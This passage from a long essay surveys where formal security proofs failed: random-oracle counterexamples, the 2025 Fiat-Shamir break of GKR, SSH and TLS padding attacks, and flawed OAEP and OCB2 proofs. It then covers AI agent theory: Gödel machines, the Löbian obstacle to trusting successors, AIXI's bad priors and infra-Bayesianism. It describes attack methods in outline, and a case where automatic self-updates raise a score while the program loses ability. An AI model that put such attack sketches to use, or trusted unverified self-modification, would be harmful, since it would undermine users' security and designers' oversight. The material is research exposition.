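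Canetti and colleagues also got around the defence of finishing the scheme first and then picking the hash function at random from a large family. Their attacker puts a description of the chosen function into the message, and the scheme checks whether that function's output matches the oracle's answer. Running an arbitrary function might take too long, so the attacker also supplies a short proof of the output that the scheme can check quickly. The resulting signature and encryption schemes are secure in the random oracle model but insecure with every real hash function.

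Nobody would build such a scheme, and the three disagreed so much about what the result implied that they wrote separate conclusions. Ran Canetti called the model a bad abstraction, since a small change to almost any scheme makes it secure in the model and insecure outside it. Oded Goldreich thought a proof in the model was a sanity check for rejecting bad designs, and suggested leaving such proofs out of papers for the time being because readers misunderstood them. Shai Halevi said he would "much rather" see standards built on schemes with these proofs than on schemes without them.

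Koblitz and Menezes are closer to Halevi. In 2019 they saw no convincing evidence that the model had failed, because every counterexample was contrived. They also thought some schemes designed to avoid the model were worse. In one of these, Bob's public key is a modulus n and a number t, and his signature s on a message with hash h satisfies sʰ = t modulo n. A thief can choose any other modulus n′, compute t′ = sʰ modulo n′, and publish n′ and t′ as a public key. Bob's signature then passes as the thief's, which would matter if Bob had signed a winning lottery ticket.

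Cryptographers are much more suspicious of proofs that treat the points of an elliptic curve as abstract objects with no coordinates. Yehuda Lindell used this simplification in 2009 to prove a Bluetooth pairing method secure. Real devices confirm a pairing by comparing a number that depends only on the points' x-coordinates. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann described an attacker who sits between two devices and changes the y-coordinates to zero. The numbers still match, and a quarter of the time both devices end up with zero as their secret key.

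The case against random oracles became harder to dismiss in 2025, when researchers attacked a proof system in use. Many such systems check a long computation by inspecting random spots in it. The prover must commit to the whole computation before learning which spots will be inspected, because otherwise a cheating prover could make only those spots correct. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed using a hash of the commitment to select the spots, so the prover can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later. Ten years later David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved that this is secure if the hash is a random oracle.

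Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) describes how Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov broke the Fiat-Shamir transformation for GKR, a protocol for proving that a program produced a certain output. They wrote a program that takes its own hash as an input, works out which spots the checker will inspect, and arranges its internal steps so that those spots look right. The trick works whichever hash function the system uses. They also showed how to hide it inside a useful program. For example, a homework-grading program could grade everyone correctly, and a student could still "prove" that it had passed a set of wrong answers.

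Polyhedra, which sold a version of the system, quickly patched it. Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev found another repair. Both repairs require the program to be simpler than the hash function, so that the program can't compute the spots. Some useful programs won't meet that requirement.

Experts disagree about the danger. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the attack exciting in theory but highly contrived, and expects no practical breaks from it. Justin Thaler worries more about ordinary software bugs. Canetti thinks someone could slip the malicious code into a complicated program during a routine change, and Yogev believes thieves could use the attack to steal money. The danger probably depends on who writes the program. The 1998 examples used an absurd cryptographic scheme that no sensible designer would have chosen, but in 2025 the scheme was a commercial product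 and only the program was odd. People who accept programs from strangers therefore have reason to worry.

The same assumption underlies proofs that a company ran the AI model it says it ran. *zkComposer* (2026) describes the Fiat-Shamir method, with the hash as a random oracle, as standard in such systems. *VRMaaS* (2026) applies the method to reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training. It calculates that trying Q hashes adds at most Q/2^κ to a cheat's chance of success, where κ is the length of the hash in bits. With 2⁸⁰ tries and a 250-bit hash, that is at most one chance in 2¹⁷⁰, but only if the hash behaves like a random oracle. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) cites the 2025 attack and leaves the Fiat-Shamir step out of its analysis. Its computer-checked proof covers the version in which a person or machine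 picks the spots at random.

### The attacker model: SSH

People use SSH to log in to remote computers. In 2002 Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre found weaknesses in how it encrypted data, proposed several repairs and proved them secure. Their definition of security assumed a powerful attacker who could, among other things, send the receiver any message. But it treated decryption as a single step, in which the receiver takes in a whole message and either accepts it or reports an error.

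An SSH receiver can't work like that. Each packet begins with its own length in encrypted form, and the receiver has to decrypt that length to know how many bytes to wait for. Only when they have all arrived can it check the tag that shows whether anyone has tampered with the packet. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson turned this into an attack:

1. Record an encrypted block from someone's session.
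2. Send that block to the receiver as the start of a new packet. The receiver decrypts it and reads the first 32 bits as a length.
3. Send more data a little at a time until the receiver reports a bad tag.
4. Count the bytes. The count gives the length, which reveals 32 bits of the original text.

OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, rejects implausible lengths, which most blocks produce. The attack therefore recovered 32 bits only about once in 262,000 attempts, and each attempt ended the connection. A secure scheme should make the chance of success far smaller. One of the repaired versions from 2002 was open to the same attack, even though its proof contained no mistake. Paterson and Watson then wrote a definition in which data arrives piece by piece, and in 2010 they proved that SSH meets it when it uses counter mode, a different way of encrypting.

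Security proofs for TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, have more than once relied on assumptions that failed in practice, as Koblitz and Menezes recount. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved TLS's encryption method secure in a model that omitted the padding that fills the last block of a message. Two years later attackers read text by learning whether the receiver had rejected a message for bad padding or for a bad authentication tag. A new version of TLS made the two errors look almost alike. In 2011 Paterson and two colleagues proved the new version secure on the assumption that nobody could tell the errors apart, and warned that the proof might not apply otherwise. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson told the errors apart by tiny differences in timing.

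The model behind the Thule radar had the same kind of gap. The moon exposed that one by accident, but attackers deliberately look for whatever a model omits. Some theorists have tried to cover every physical leak at once by assuming that an attacker learns at most, say, half the bits of a key. Koblitz and Menezes ask how anyone could know that, since how much leaks depends on the device and on how close the attacker can get to it.

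### Errors in the proofs: OAEP and OCB2

OAEP, which Bellare and Rogaway published in 1994, prepares a message before a function such as RSA encrypts it. It picks a random number r, uses two hash functions G and H, and writes ⊕ for an operation that flips the bits of one string wherever the other has a 1:

s = (message followed by zeros) ⊕ G(r)

t = r ⊕ H(s)

The sender then encrypts s and t together. The proof had to cover an attacker who can get other ciphertexts decrypted. The argument was that anyone who makes a valid ciphertext must have computed G(r), and so must already know the message inside. Decrypting the ciphertext would then reveal nothing new to the attacker.

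In 2001 Victor Shoup noticed that this doesn't hold for an attacker who starts from somebody else's ciphertext. He imagined an encryption function that leaves s visible and lets people flip chosen bits of the hidden t. The attacker flips some message bits in s to get s′, then flips t by H(s) ⊕ H(s′), which leaves r unchanged. The new ciphertext is valid and decrypts to the altered message. The attacker asks for that decryption and flips the same bits back to recover the original message, without knowing r.

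RSA doesn't have the properties that this attack needs. Within months, Shoup and others had proved that the popular combination of OAEP with RSA is secure in the random oracle model, though with a looser reduction. The error in the general theorem had gone uncorrected for seven years, and by then standards bodies had adopted OAEP, partly because of its proof.

Rogaway published OCB2 in 2004 as a fast way to encrypt data and detect tampering, with a proof of its security, and it became part of an ISO standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found that an attacker who sees the encryption of one suitable message can forge another with certainty. Within weeks other researchers extended the attack to read secret messages.

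The mistake was to rely on a theorem whose condition OCB2 did not meet. OCB2 uses a building block that disguises data with a mask, either before encryption only or both before and after. The theorem shows that this building block is secure if the same mask is never used in both ways, but OCB2 used one mask in both ways when it handled the last block of a message. A proof checker would have required a proof that OCB2 met the condition before the theorem could be applied, and that step would have failed.

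Koblitz and Menezes list ten flawed proofs for schemes of practical importance, seven of them from the field's two most prestigious conferences. They blame deadlines and the pressure to publish. Authors usually put proofs in an appendix, which reviewers don't have to read. The number of papers on the main preprint server rose from under four a week in 2002 to 24 a week in 2018. The social checking that De Millo and colleagues described worked poorly here. Cryptographers reused OAEP's theorem for seven years, but apparently few read the proof closely.

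### Which assumptions deserve trust

In 2003 Moni Naor proposed sorting assumptions by how easily someone could show that they were false. In 2011 Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs gave the definition now in common use, which calls an assumption falsifiable if it can be stated as a game between an attacker and a referee with limited computing time. The referee sends the attacker a random challenge, may exchange more messages with the attacker, and then declares a win or a loss. The assumption is that no efficient attacker wins noticeably more often than some fixed rate, such as zero, or one half when there are only two possible answers. For factoring, the referee multiplies two large random primes and sends the product, and the attacker wins by returning the primes. Anyone who can factor efficiently can therefore show publicly that the assumption is false without revealing their method.

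Some assumptions are not falsifiable. A "knowledge assumption", for example, states that anyone who can produce a certain kind of number must know a particular secret behind it. Refuting it would require showing that an attacker can produce the number without knowing the secret, and no referee can test what the attacker knows by looking at the answers. Such assumptions are hard to avoid because, as Gentry and Wichs proved, no standard reduction can base the security of short, non-interactive proofs of general statements on a falsifiable assumption. This is one reason people who build such proof systems rely on random oracles.

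In a 2016 position paper, Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai argued for stricter rules on assumptions. They wanted each assumption to be a simple, falsifiable statement about a problem that anyone can sample and check, with no mention of the scheme it supports. Otherwise a designer could more or less assume that the scheme is secure and then prove it. Past failures support their argument. Koblitz and Menezes describe a dozen or so unusual assumptions that proved false or much weaker than claimed, many of them invented for one particular scheme. An attack on one scheme that was supposed to provide 128 bits of security recovered its keys in a few seconds.

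Koblitz and Menezes also explain that an odd assumption can stay unbroken for a while because researchers may have little reason to attack it. Refuting the assumption may not break the scheme, since the reduction runs in only one direction. The designers can then publish a new proof from a slightly different assumption, and the researcher has wasted a year.

The assumption behind SIKE was falsifiable, though, and easy to state without mentioning SIKE. Microsoft had even run Naor's game with cash prizes. Meeting these criteria makes it likely that a false assumption will be exposed if someone finds an attack, but it is not evidence that the assumption is true.

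Open competitions are meant to produce that evidence by giving many people a reason to attack. NIST accepted 69 candidates in 2017 and published every design. The entrants had the skills to break each other's work, and a successful break earned them a publication and removed a competitor. In early 2022 Ward Beullens recovered a key for Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. Researchers broke SIKE that summer, weeks after NIST had moved it to a fourth round. Both breaks came before NIST had standardized either scheme, whereas OCB2 had been a standard for nine years when it was broken.

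A competition can still miss a scheme's flaws for a long time, as it did with SIKE, which passed three rounds. Scrutiny is also uneven, since people attack what they understand. The surviving schemes may also share a weakness. Costello pointed out in 2021 that five of the seven finalists relied on structured lattices, so one mathematical advance could have weakened all five. NIST also chose a signature scheme that relies only on hash functions, and in 2025 it picked HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for its main lattice-based encryption scheme.

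Engineers can also combine schemes so that the system stays secure if one of them fails. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on live web traffic, but only together with X25519, an older method based on elliptic curves. The two computers in each connection agreed on one secret with each method and mixed both into the final key, so an eavesdropper would need to break both methods. When SIKE was broken three years later, anyone who had recorded that traffic still had to break X25519. A large quantum computer could do that, so the combination no longer gave the protection that SIKE had been added to provide, but it was no worse than X25519 alone. For signatures, the receiver can require a valid one from each of two schemes. The method of mixing secrets needs its own proof, and combining schemes helps less if they are likely to fail together, as two lattice schemes might.

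### The dispute over "provable security"

Koblitz and Menezes object first to the terms "proof of security" and "provable security", because an outsider who hears them will expect certainty, as with the claim that VIPER was proved. They would use "argument" instead, which invites people to question it. Menezes (2012), in *Another Look at Provable Security*, mentions three things that make the proofs hard to interpret: loose reductions, contrived assumptions, and definitions that consider only one user. The last matters because an attacker content to break into any one of a million accounts may have a million times the chance of success.

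They also think that proofs can make schemes worse. MQV, an older method for agreeing on keys, had each side check the other's public key, because skipping this check had allowed a known attack. Krawczyk designed a faster variant in 2005 and dropped the check because the proof seemed to work without it. The proof had flaws, and some versions of the variant were vulnerable to the attack the check had prevented.

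Goldreich replied in 2006 with an essay, "On Post-Modern Cryptography", that treated the critique as an attack on scientific rigour. He credits rigorous proofs with turning cryptography from an art into a science, as do Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell, who wrote a standard textbook. On this view, the only evidence for a scheme with no proof is that past attacks have failed, and attackers keep improving. Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject proofs in cryptography because they fall short of those in pure mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes agree with that remark and deny being post-modernists or opponents of proof.

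Goldreich defends security proofs, but he thinks that a proof in the random oracle model is no evidence at all that a real scheme is secure. Koblitz and Menezes find such proofs about as reliable as any other kind, although they are critics of security proofs in general. Goldreich seems to be right about the logic, because the inference from the model to a real hash function is invalid, but for a quarter of a century Koblitz and Menezes's view was the better predictor of whether real schemes would be secure.

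A narrower argument over NMAC, a method for authenticating messages, illustrates the quarrel. In 2006 Bellare concluded from a proof that NMAC with a common hash function was safe for up to about 2⁶⁰ queries. Koblitz and Menezes noticed in 2012 that the proof's reduction used a piece of advice that exists mathematically but could not be found in practice. The proof's assumption therefore had to hold even against attackers who are given such advice. Bellare had estimated the assumption's strength from ordinary attacks, and allowing for the advice lowers the guarantee to at most 2³⁰ queries. Bellare answered that specialists knew this kind of theorem includes such attackers. That defends the theorem, but the evidence still supported a weaker assumption than the one the theorem used.

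Shoup wrote in the late 1990s that a reduction leaves an attacker no option but a full-frontal assault on the hard problem, and added "Period." SSH and TLS show that this was wrong. Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot, who surveyed the science of security, concluded that neither proofs nor the critics' alternative of skilled attack and sound engineering can show that a system is safe from future attacks. They concluded that the useful question is how far a property of the mathematical system carries over to the real one.

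Proofs have been useful even where an assumption failed. Reductions let hundreds of schemes rest on a few problems, so attackers can concentrate on those problems and everyone knows which schemes depend on them. When SIKE was broken, cryptographers could tell quickly which other isogeny schemes published the points the attack needed and which did not. Shoup found the gap in OAEP by reading its proof, and the repaired proof showed which property RSA has that the imaginary function lacks. The 2002 analysis of SSH first found real weaknesses, and its definition was precise enough for Paterson and Watson to correct.

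Koblitz and Menezes grant that proofs rule out whole classes of attack, which lets testers spend their time on the rest. They add, crediting Brian Snow, that proofs help attackers in the same way.

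## 2003 to 2020: agents that reason from their own axioms

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code whenever it proves that the rewrite is useful. When an attack breaks a cryptographic scheme, people can withdraw the scheme and look for the false assumption. They may not have that chance with a program that acts on its own proofs without anyone checking them.

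### The Gödel machine and its axioms

A Gödel machine is a theoretical design for a program with two parts that run at the same time. One part interacts with the world, for example by steering a robot. The other searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would give higher utility than continuing unchanged. When it finds one, it makes the switch. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

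Schmidhuber proved that every such switch is "globally optimal". If the machine carries on unchanged, it also keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later. So a proof that switching now beats carrying on also proves that switching now beats waiting for any later rewrite. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and it measures utility by the axioms the machine started with. The designer has to supply six kinds of axioms.

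| Kind of axiom | Example | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The instruction counter goes up by one each step unless there is a jump | The new code does something other than what the machine proved |
| Reward and cost | Total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads 11 | The machine misjudges what its actions earn or cost |
| Environment | Inputs come from an unknown probability distribution in a given set | The rewrite helps only in worlds unlike the real one |
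| Uncertainty and text | The usual rules of arithmetic, probability and handling strings of symbols | Valid-looking steps lead from truths to falsehoods |
| Initial state | Bits 7 to 9 of memory start as 010 | The proofs are about a program that isn't the one running |
| Utility | The goal is expected total reward over the remaining lifetime | The machine gets better at the wrong thing |

Suppose a Gödel machine controls the braking robot, and its axioms include the assumption that the brakes always slow the robot by at least 2 m/s². It might prove that waiting to brake until the robot is a metre from the wall saves time and has no drawback, and rewrite itself to brake there. On a mopped floor, the brakes slow the robot by less than the axiom assumes, so it hits the wall.

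A false axiom can do much worse damage if it contradicts a sensor reading. The machine can turn the current contents of its memory, including sensor readings, into theorems without further proof. If its axioms also state that the speed sensor is accurate, a reading of 1 m/s² on the wet floor contradicts them. A contradiction implies every statement, so the machine could prove that any rewrite is useful, and it would carry out whichever one its searcher proved useful first.

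Schmidhuber partly answers this by allowing axioms to be probabilistic. If they give the brakes only a 99.9% chance of working as described, a bad reading is unlikely but doesn't contradict them. He thinks a realistic machine should treat its own hardware this way too, since physical hardware makes errors. No theorem about the hardware is then certain, a conclusion Fetzer would have agreed with. The answer is only partial because the 99.9% is itself an axiom and may be wrong.

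If the environment axioms allow for many kinds of floor, the machine can learn from experience which kind it is on. It can even change its axioms or its utility function, but only after proving from the old ones that the change is worthwhile. This requirement stops it from adopting a bogus utility function that promises enormous rewards, but it also preserves any mistake the designer made in the original function.

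### Improvements that no proof reaches

Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, worked out how much it misses. They consider any automatic gate that always reaches a decision on whether to accept an update, and they use a very simple score: a program gets 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program outputs 0. Someone submits a replacement that runs the gate on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict calls for:

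- If the gate accepts the replacement, it outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a useless update.
- If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1, so the gate has turned down a real improvement.

So no gate can accept all the real improvements and nothing else. Hiding the gate's code makes the awkward program harder to write, but that program still exists. Randomizing the gate's decisions doesn't help either, if its chance of error must stay below a third.

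If its axioms are true, a gate that accepts only updates proven to be improvements, like the Gödel machine's, can err only by rejecting real improvements. Moser and colleagues show that it rejects infinitely many. No computer can list all the real improvements, because that would mean establishing that certain programs never output 1, however long they run. But a computer can list all the updates the gate accepts, by checking every possible proof in turn. If the gate rejected only finitely many improvements, adding them to that list would give a complete list of real improvements, which is impossible.

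These are worst cases, and passing up improvements doesn't in itself make a machine dangerous. The same paper's result about utility is more worrying. Someone who can't test a program forever may put a time limit in the score. A program that solves all ten of its tasks correctly but too slowly would then score 0. If an update makes one task fast and gives up on another, the score rises to 1, but the program can now solve only nine tasks. After five such updates, it scores 5 and can solve only five tasks. Every update provably improved the score, and no adversary was involved.

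### The Löbian obstacle

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that build or approve their successors. Suppose an agent reasons with a theory T, a set of axioms that includes arithmetic, and takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is considering a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. Approving it ought to be easy:

1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
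2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So everything the successor does is safe.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The second is harder to establish because the agent can't check each of the successor's actions beforehand, since a better successor is useful largely because it will think of things the agent hasn't. The agent therefore needs T to prove, for every action, "if T proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". In 1955 Martin Löb proved that T can prove a statement of the form "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T already proves φ.

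Löb's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose T does prove "if T proves φ, then φ". Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence L that means "if T proves L, then φ". Now reason inside T:

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then φ", because that is what L means.
2. If T proves something, T also proves that it does, since checking a proof is only arithmetic. So T proves "T proves L".
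3. From these two, T proves φ.
4. By the starting assumption, φ follows.

The four steps establish "if T proves L, then φ", which is L. So T proves L, and therefore also proves "T proves L". From these, T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", this is Gödel's theorem that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency. If φ is "turning left at noon is safe", the agent can trust the successor's proof of φ only if the agent could already have proved φ itself. Adding the missing statements to T as axioms doesn't help, because if T contained "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ, it would prove every φ and be inconsistent.

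The problem also affects an agent that is considering rewriting itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such an agent can't affirm that even its current reasoning is sound. For the Gödel machine, this makes some rewrites much harder to justify than others. It might prove that doubling the speed of one subroutine is worthwhile. But if the benefit of a rewrite depends on the new program's later proofs being true, the machine has no general way to prove that they will be.

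The obstacle also arises for agents other than Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) found it in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents. A logic of knowledge usually has the law "if the agent knows φ, then φ is true". If the agent can also form sentences about its own knowledge, just as L is a sentence about T's proofs, Löb's argument derives a contradiction from this law.

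### Ways round it, and what they cost

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ be T₁ plus the axiom that whatever T₁ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, because T₁₀ includes the axiom that whatever T₉ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₈, but the tenth successor uses T₀ and can't approve another. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand successors, but the first agent then relies on a thousand extra axioms, and each generation can still prove less than the one before.

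Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to build an endless sequence of agents, each able to justify the next, without any agent's proving power falling below a chosen level. So the obstacle isn't absolute. But they called this only a partial solution to the underlying puzzle, and they left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions using probabilities instead of proofs, as any robot in the physical world must.

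Another option is to forbid the agent to rewrite some of its code, such as the part that checks proofs. The agent then never has to approve a new checker, but it also can't improve or repair the old one. The 2024 paper on logics of knowledge changes the logic instead and proposes two systems that avoid the contradiction. The usual principles about knowledge produce the contradiction together, so the designer must choose at least one that the agent can do without.

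At a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed replacing "true" and "false" with probabilities. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the workshop's result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

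It works by making the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs very slightly blurred. Consider the sentence G, "the agent gives G a probability below one half". An agent that knew all its own probabilities exactly would be stuck:

- If it gives G less than one half, it knows that G is true and should give it 1.
- If it gives G more than one half, it knows that G is false and should give it 0.
- If it gives G exactly one half, it again knows that G is false and should give it 0.

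The workshop's rule is weaker. If the agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that the probability lies between them. It can then give G a probability of one half and be sure that this probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, or within any narrower range around one half. It can never rule out that the probability is slightly below one half, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

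A tiny error in self-knowledge seems acceptable. The larger problem is that the proof shows only that such a set of probabilities exists and gives no method for computing them, so nobody could program an agent with them.

### Does accepting a theory commit anyone to its consistency?

Someone who uses arithmetic every day but won't say that it is consistent seems confused. The logician Solomon Feferman and others held that a person who accepts a theory is implicitly committed to more than the theory proves, including its consistency. Turing had already studied in 1939 the effect of adding a theory's consistency as a new axiom, then the consistency of the enlarged theory, and so on. Each theory in this sequence proves the consistency of the previous one but not its own. Verifying HOL Light's kernel with a stronger axiom was a similar step.

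The philosopher Walter Dean has disputed that accepting a theory's axioms commits someone to accepting its consistency. On one well-known view, a weak theory of arithmetic proves exactly what someone can establish without assuming an infinite collection. A person who accepts that theory because they trust only such reasoning then has no grounds for accepting its consistency, which the theory can't prove. So whether the commitment follows may depend on why someone accepted the axioms.

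Feferman's view fits most mathematicians better, since they accept arithmetic because they think it is true, and true statements can't contradict each other. But the dispute matters less for an agent's safety than it might seem, because being committed to the consistency of a theory isn't evidence that the theory is consistent. Gottlob Frege was committed to the consistency of the axioms on which he founded arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. If an agent's designers have good reasons to believe T, they probably also have good reasons to believe that T is consistent, and they can add its consistency as an axiom.

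### An ideal Bayesian agent with a bad prior

Most AI systems learn from data instead of proving theorems, but they also make assumptions. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which is a probability for each way the world might be, and updates it with evidence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proof-based agents also need a prior to prove anything about their environment. Since that prior is arbitrary, their proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

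People usually hope that evidence will soon outweigh the prior. Theorems show this for pure prediction. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior gives some probability to every computable pattern, and more to patterns that short programs can produce. A program's length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect the programming language. Changing the language changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant.

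Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent, too demanding for any computer to run, that uses such a prior to choose actions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no similar guarantee holds for it. Pick any behaviour that a computer could follow, however foolish. They construct a universal prior that makes AIXI stick to it, as long as the agent expects the behaviour to earn more than some small reward ε:

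1. Start with an ordinary universal prior.
2. Imagine a world that looks exactly as this prior predicts while the agent follows the chosen behaviour, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
3. Make a new prior that mixes the two, with weights in the ratio of 1 for the hell world to ε for the ordinary prior.

With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure leads to hell. Departing is therefore worth at most about 0.0099, while obeying is worth more than 0.01, so the agent obeys. As long as it obeys, both parts of the mixture predict exactly the same observations, so the 99% never changes, even if the agent lives forever.

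For example, suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the chosen behaviour gets every third bit right. AIXI with this prior will be right a third of the time forever, although flipping a coin would be right half the time on average.

Leike and Hutter describe a second bad prior, for an agent with a limited lifetime, in which the first part of each program scrambles the agent's actions. When the agent averages over all the programs, its actions make no difference to what it expects, so every behaviour counts as optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all. That version picks its actions using programs that come with proofs about their own future reward.

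AIXI is also, by definition, the most intelligent agent on a mathematical scale of intelligence when the scale and the agent use the same universal prior. If their priors differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and for some choices of the scale's prior, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

Such a prior may seem an unlikely choice, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the universal machines behind their examples unnatural, but "natural" has proved hard to define. One idea is that the chosen machine and a standard one should each be able to imitate the other with a short extra program. The machine behind the hell prior can meet this requirement. For ε = 0.01, it needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the standard machine, and the standard machine needs only a short program to imitate it if the foolish behaviour is simple. Someone would also still have to choose the standard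 machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to define a natural machine by how easily machines imitate one another, but found that the average he was looking for doesn't exist.

The examples show that intelligence and enough time cannot make up for every prior, since AIXI has unlimited computing power and time. They do not show that an ordinary prior would go this badly wrong.

Making the agent explore helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. About one time in a hundred, the fearful agent would act as though there were no hell, and it would soon discover that its fear was mistaken. Tor Lattimore designed another exploring agent, which approaches the best possible average performance whichever universal machine is used.

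But an agent explores by doing things whose results it doesn't know. Leike and Hutter note that Lattimore's agent has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. If hell is real, the agent can't escape after its first test. They add that an agent can meet this standard by walking into a trap, because once it can't escape, even a very low reward may be the best available. A robot can safely explore how its brakes behave only if somebody has already established that the test area is safe, which is another axiom about the world.

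### Infra-Bayesianism: a guarantee for the worst case

Even with a sensible prior, none of an agent's hypotheses can describe the world perfectly. The hypotheses have to be simple enough for the agent to compute with, but the world contains the agent itself and may contain other agents that are more complex still. Theorems that assume one of the hypotheses is exactly right therefore do not apply.

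Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, proposed infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to deal with this. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* explains that an agent that can't learn the whole truth may still learn some property of the world, such as "every other bit is 0". A hypothesis then becomes the set of all possible worlds with that property, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the worlds in the set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty.

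The agent judges each policy by the world in the set where it does worst, and chooses the policy whose worst result is best:

guarantee of a policy = its lowest expected reward in any world in the set

If the real world is in the set, the agent can expect to do at least as well as it would in the set's worst world. Kosoy and Appel jokingly say that "Murphy" chooses the worst world.

They give an example in which an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In a world called Copy, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In another, called Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent doesn't know which world it is in.

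| Policy | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse Heads | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should always say "tails". But if the coin lands heads and the agent reconsiders, saying "heads" earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other, while saying "tails" earns 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The two options now look equally good, so the agent might drop a plan that was clearly better before the flip.

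Much of the theory's mathematics exists to prevent this. The agent has to remember what its plan would have earned had the coin landed tails, which is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads after weighting by the one-half chance of tails. With those figures added back in, saying "heads" guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0.5, as before. An ordinary Bayesian doesn't need this record, because what would have happened after tails adds the same amount to both options. For this agent, those earnings can change which world is the worst.

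*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) recommends the approach for safety when the agent's models may all be wrong or the environment may respond to the agent's policy. Both are common reasons for a guarantee to fail, and averaging over models can hide them. Some proposals for guaranteed safe AI use sets of models for the same purpose.

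This approach makes the agent more cautious. If the robot's set contains floors that allow braking at anywhere from 1 to 2 m/s², it has to leave 2 metres to stop when travelling at 2 m/s. Adding a patch of ice that allows only 0.1 m/s² raises that to 20 metres. If the set includes a floor with no grip at all, no distance is enough, and the robot can guarantee its safety only by staying where it is. Somebody therefore has to decide which floors to leave out. An agent with several sets to choose between also needs a prior over the sets, so the problem of choosing a prior remains, in a milder form.

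It is milder because "the floor allows at least 1 m/s²" is much easier to support with evidence than an exact probability for every kind of floor. But the guarantee still depends on the real world being in the set. A designer can include every floor in the building, wet and dry, but if no world in the set has a broken brake cable, the robot will still hit the wall when its cable snaps.

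## 2009 to 2022: where verified software turned out to be wrong

In 2009 a group in Sydney completed a proof about seL4, an operating system kernel, and published a list of the proof's assumptions. Anyone who wanted to break seL4 could start with the weakest assumption on the list. Over the next thirteen years, researchers also searched verified compilers and server software for bugs, and their findings are good evidence of which axioms fail in practice.

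### The seL4 proof and its list of assumptions

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so one bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a very small kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, a language for writing individual processor instructions. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that the kernel's C code does only what an abstract specification allows.

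They put a more detailed specification between the abstract one and the C code. For example, the abstract specification allows the kernel to run any program that is ready, while the detailed one fixes an order of priority, and the C code stores that order in linked lists. They proved that the detailed specification satisfies the abstract one, and that the C code satisfies the detailed one. If the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in a loop, and no malformed request can subvert it, even one from a malicious program.

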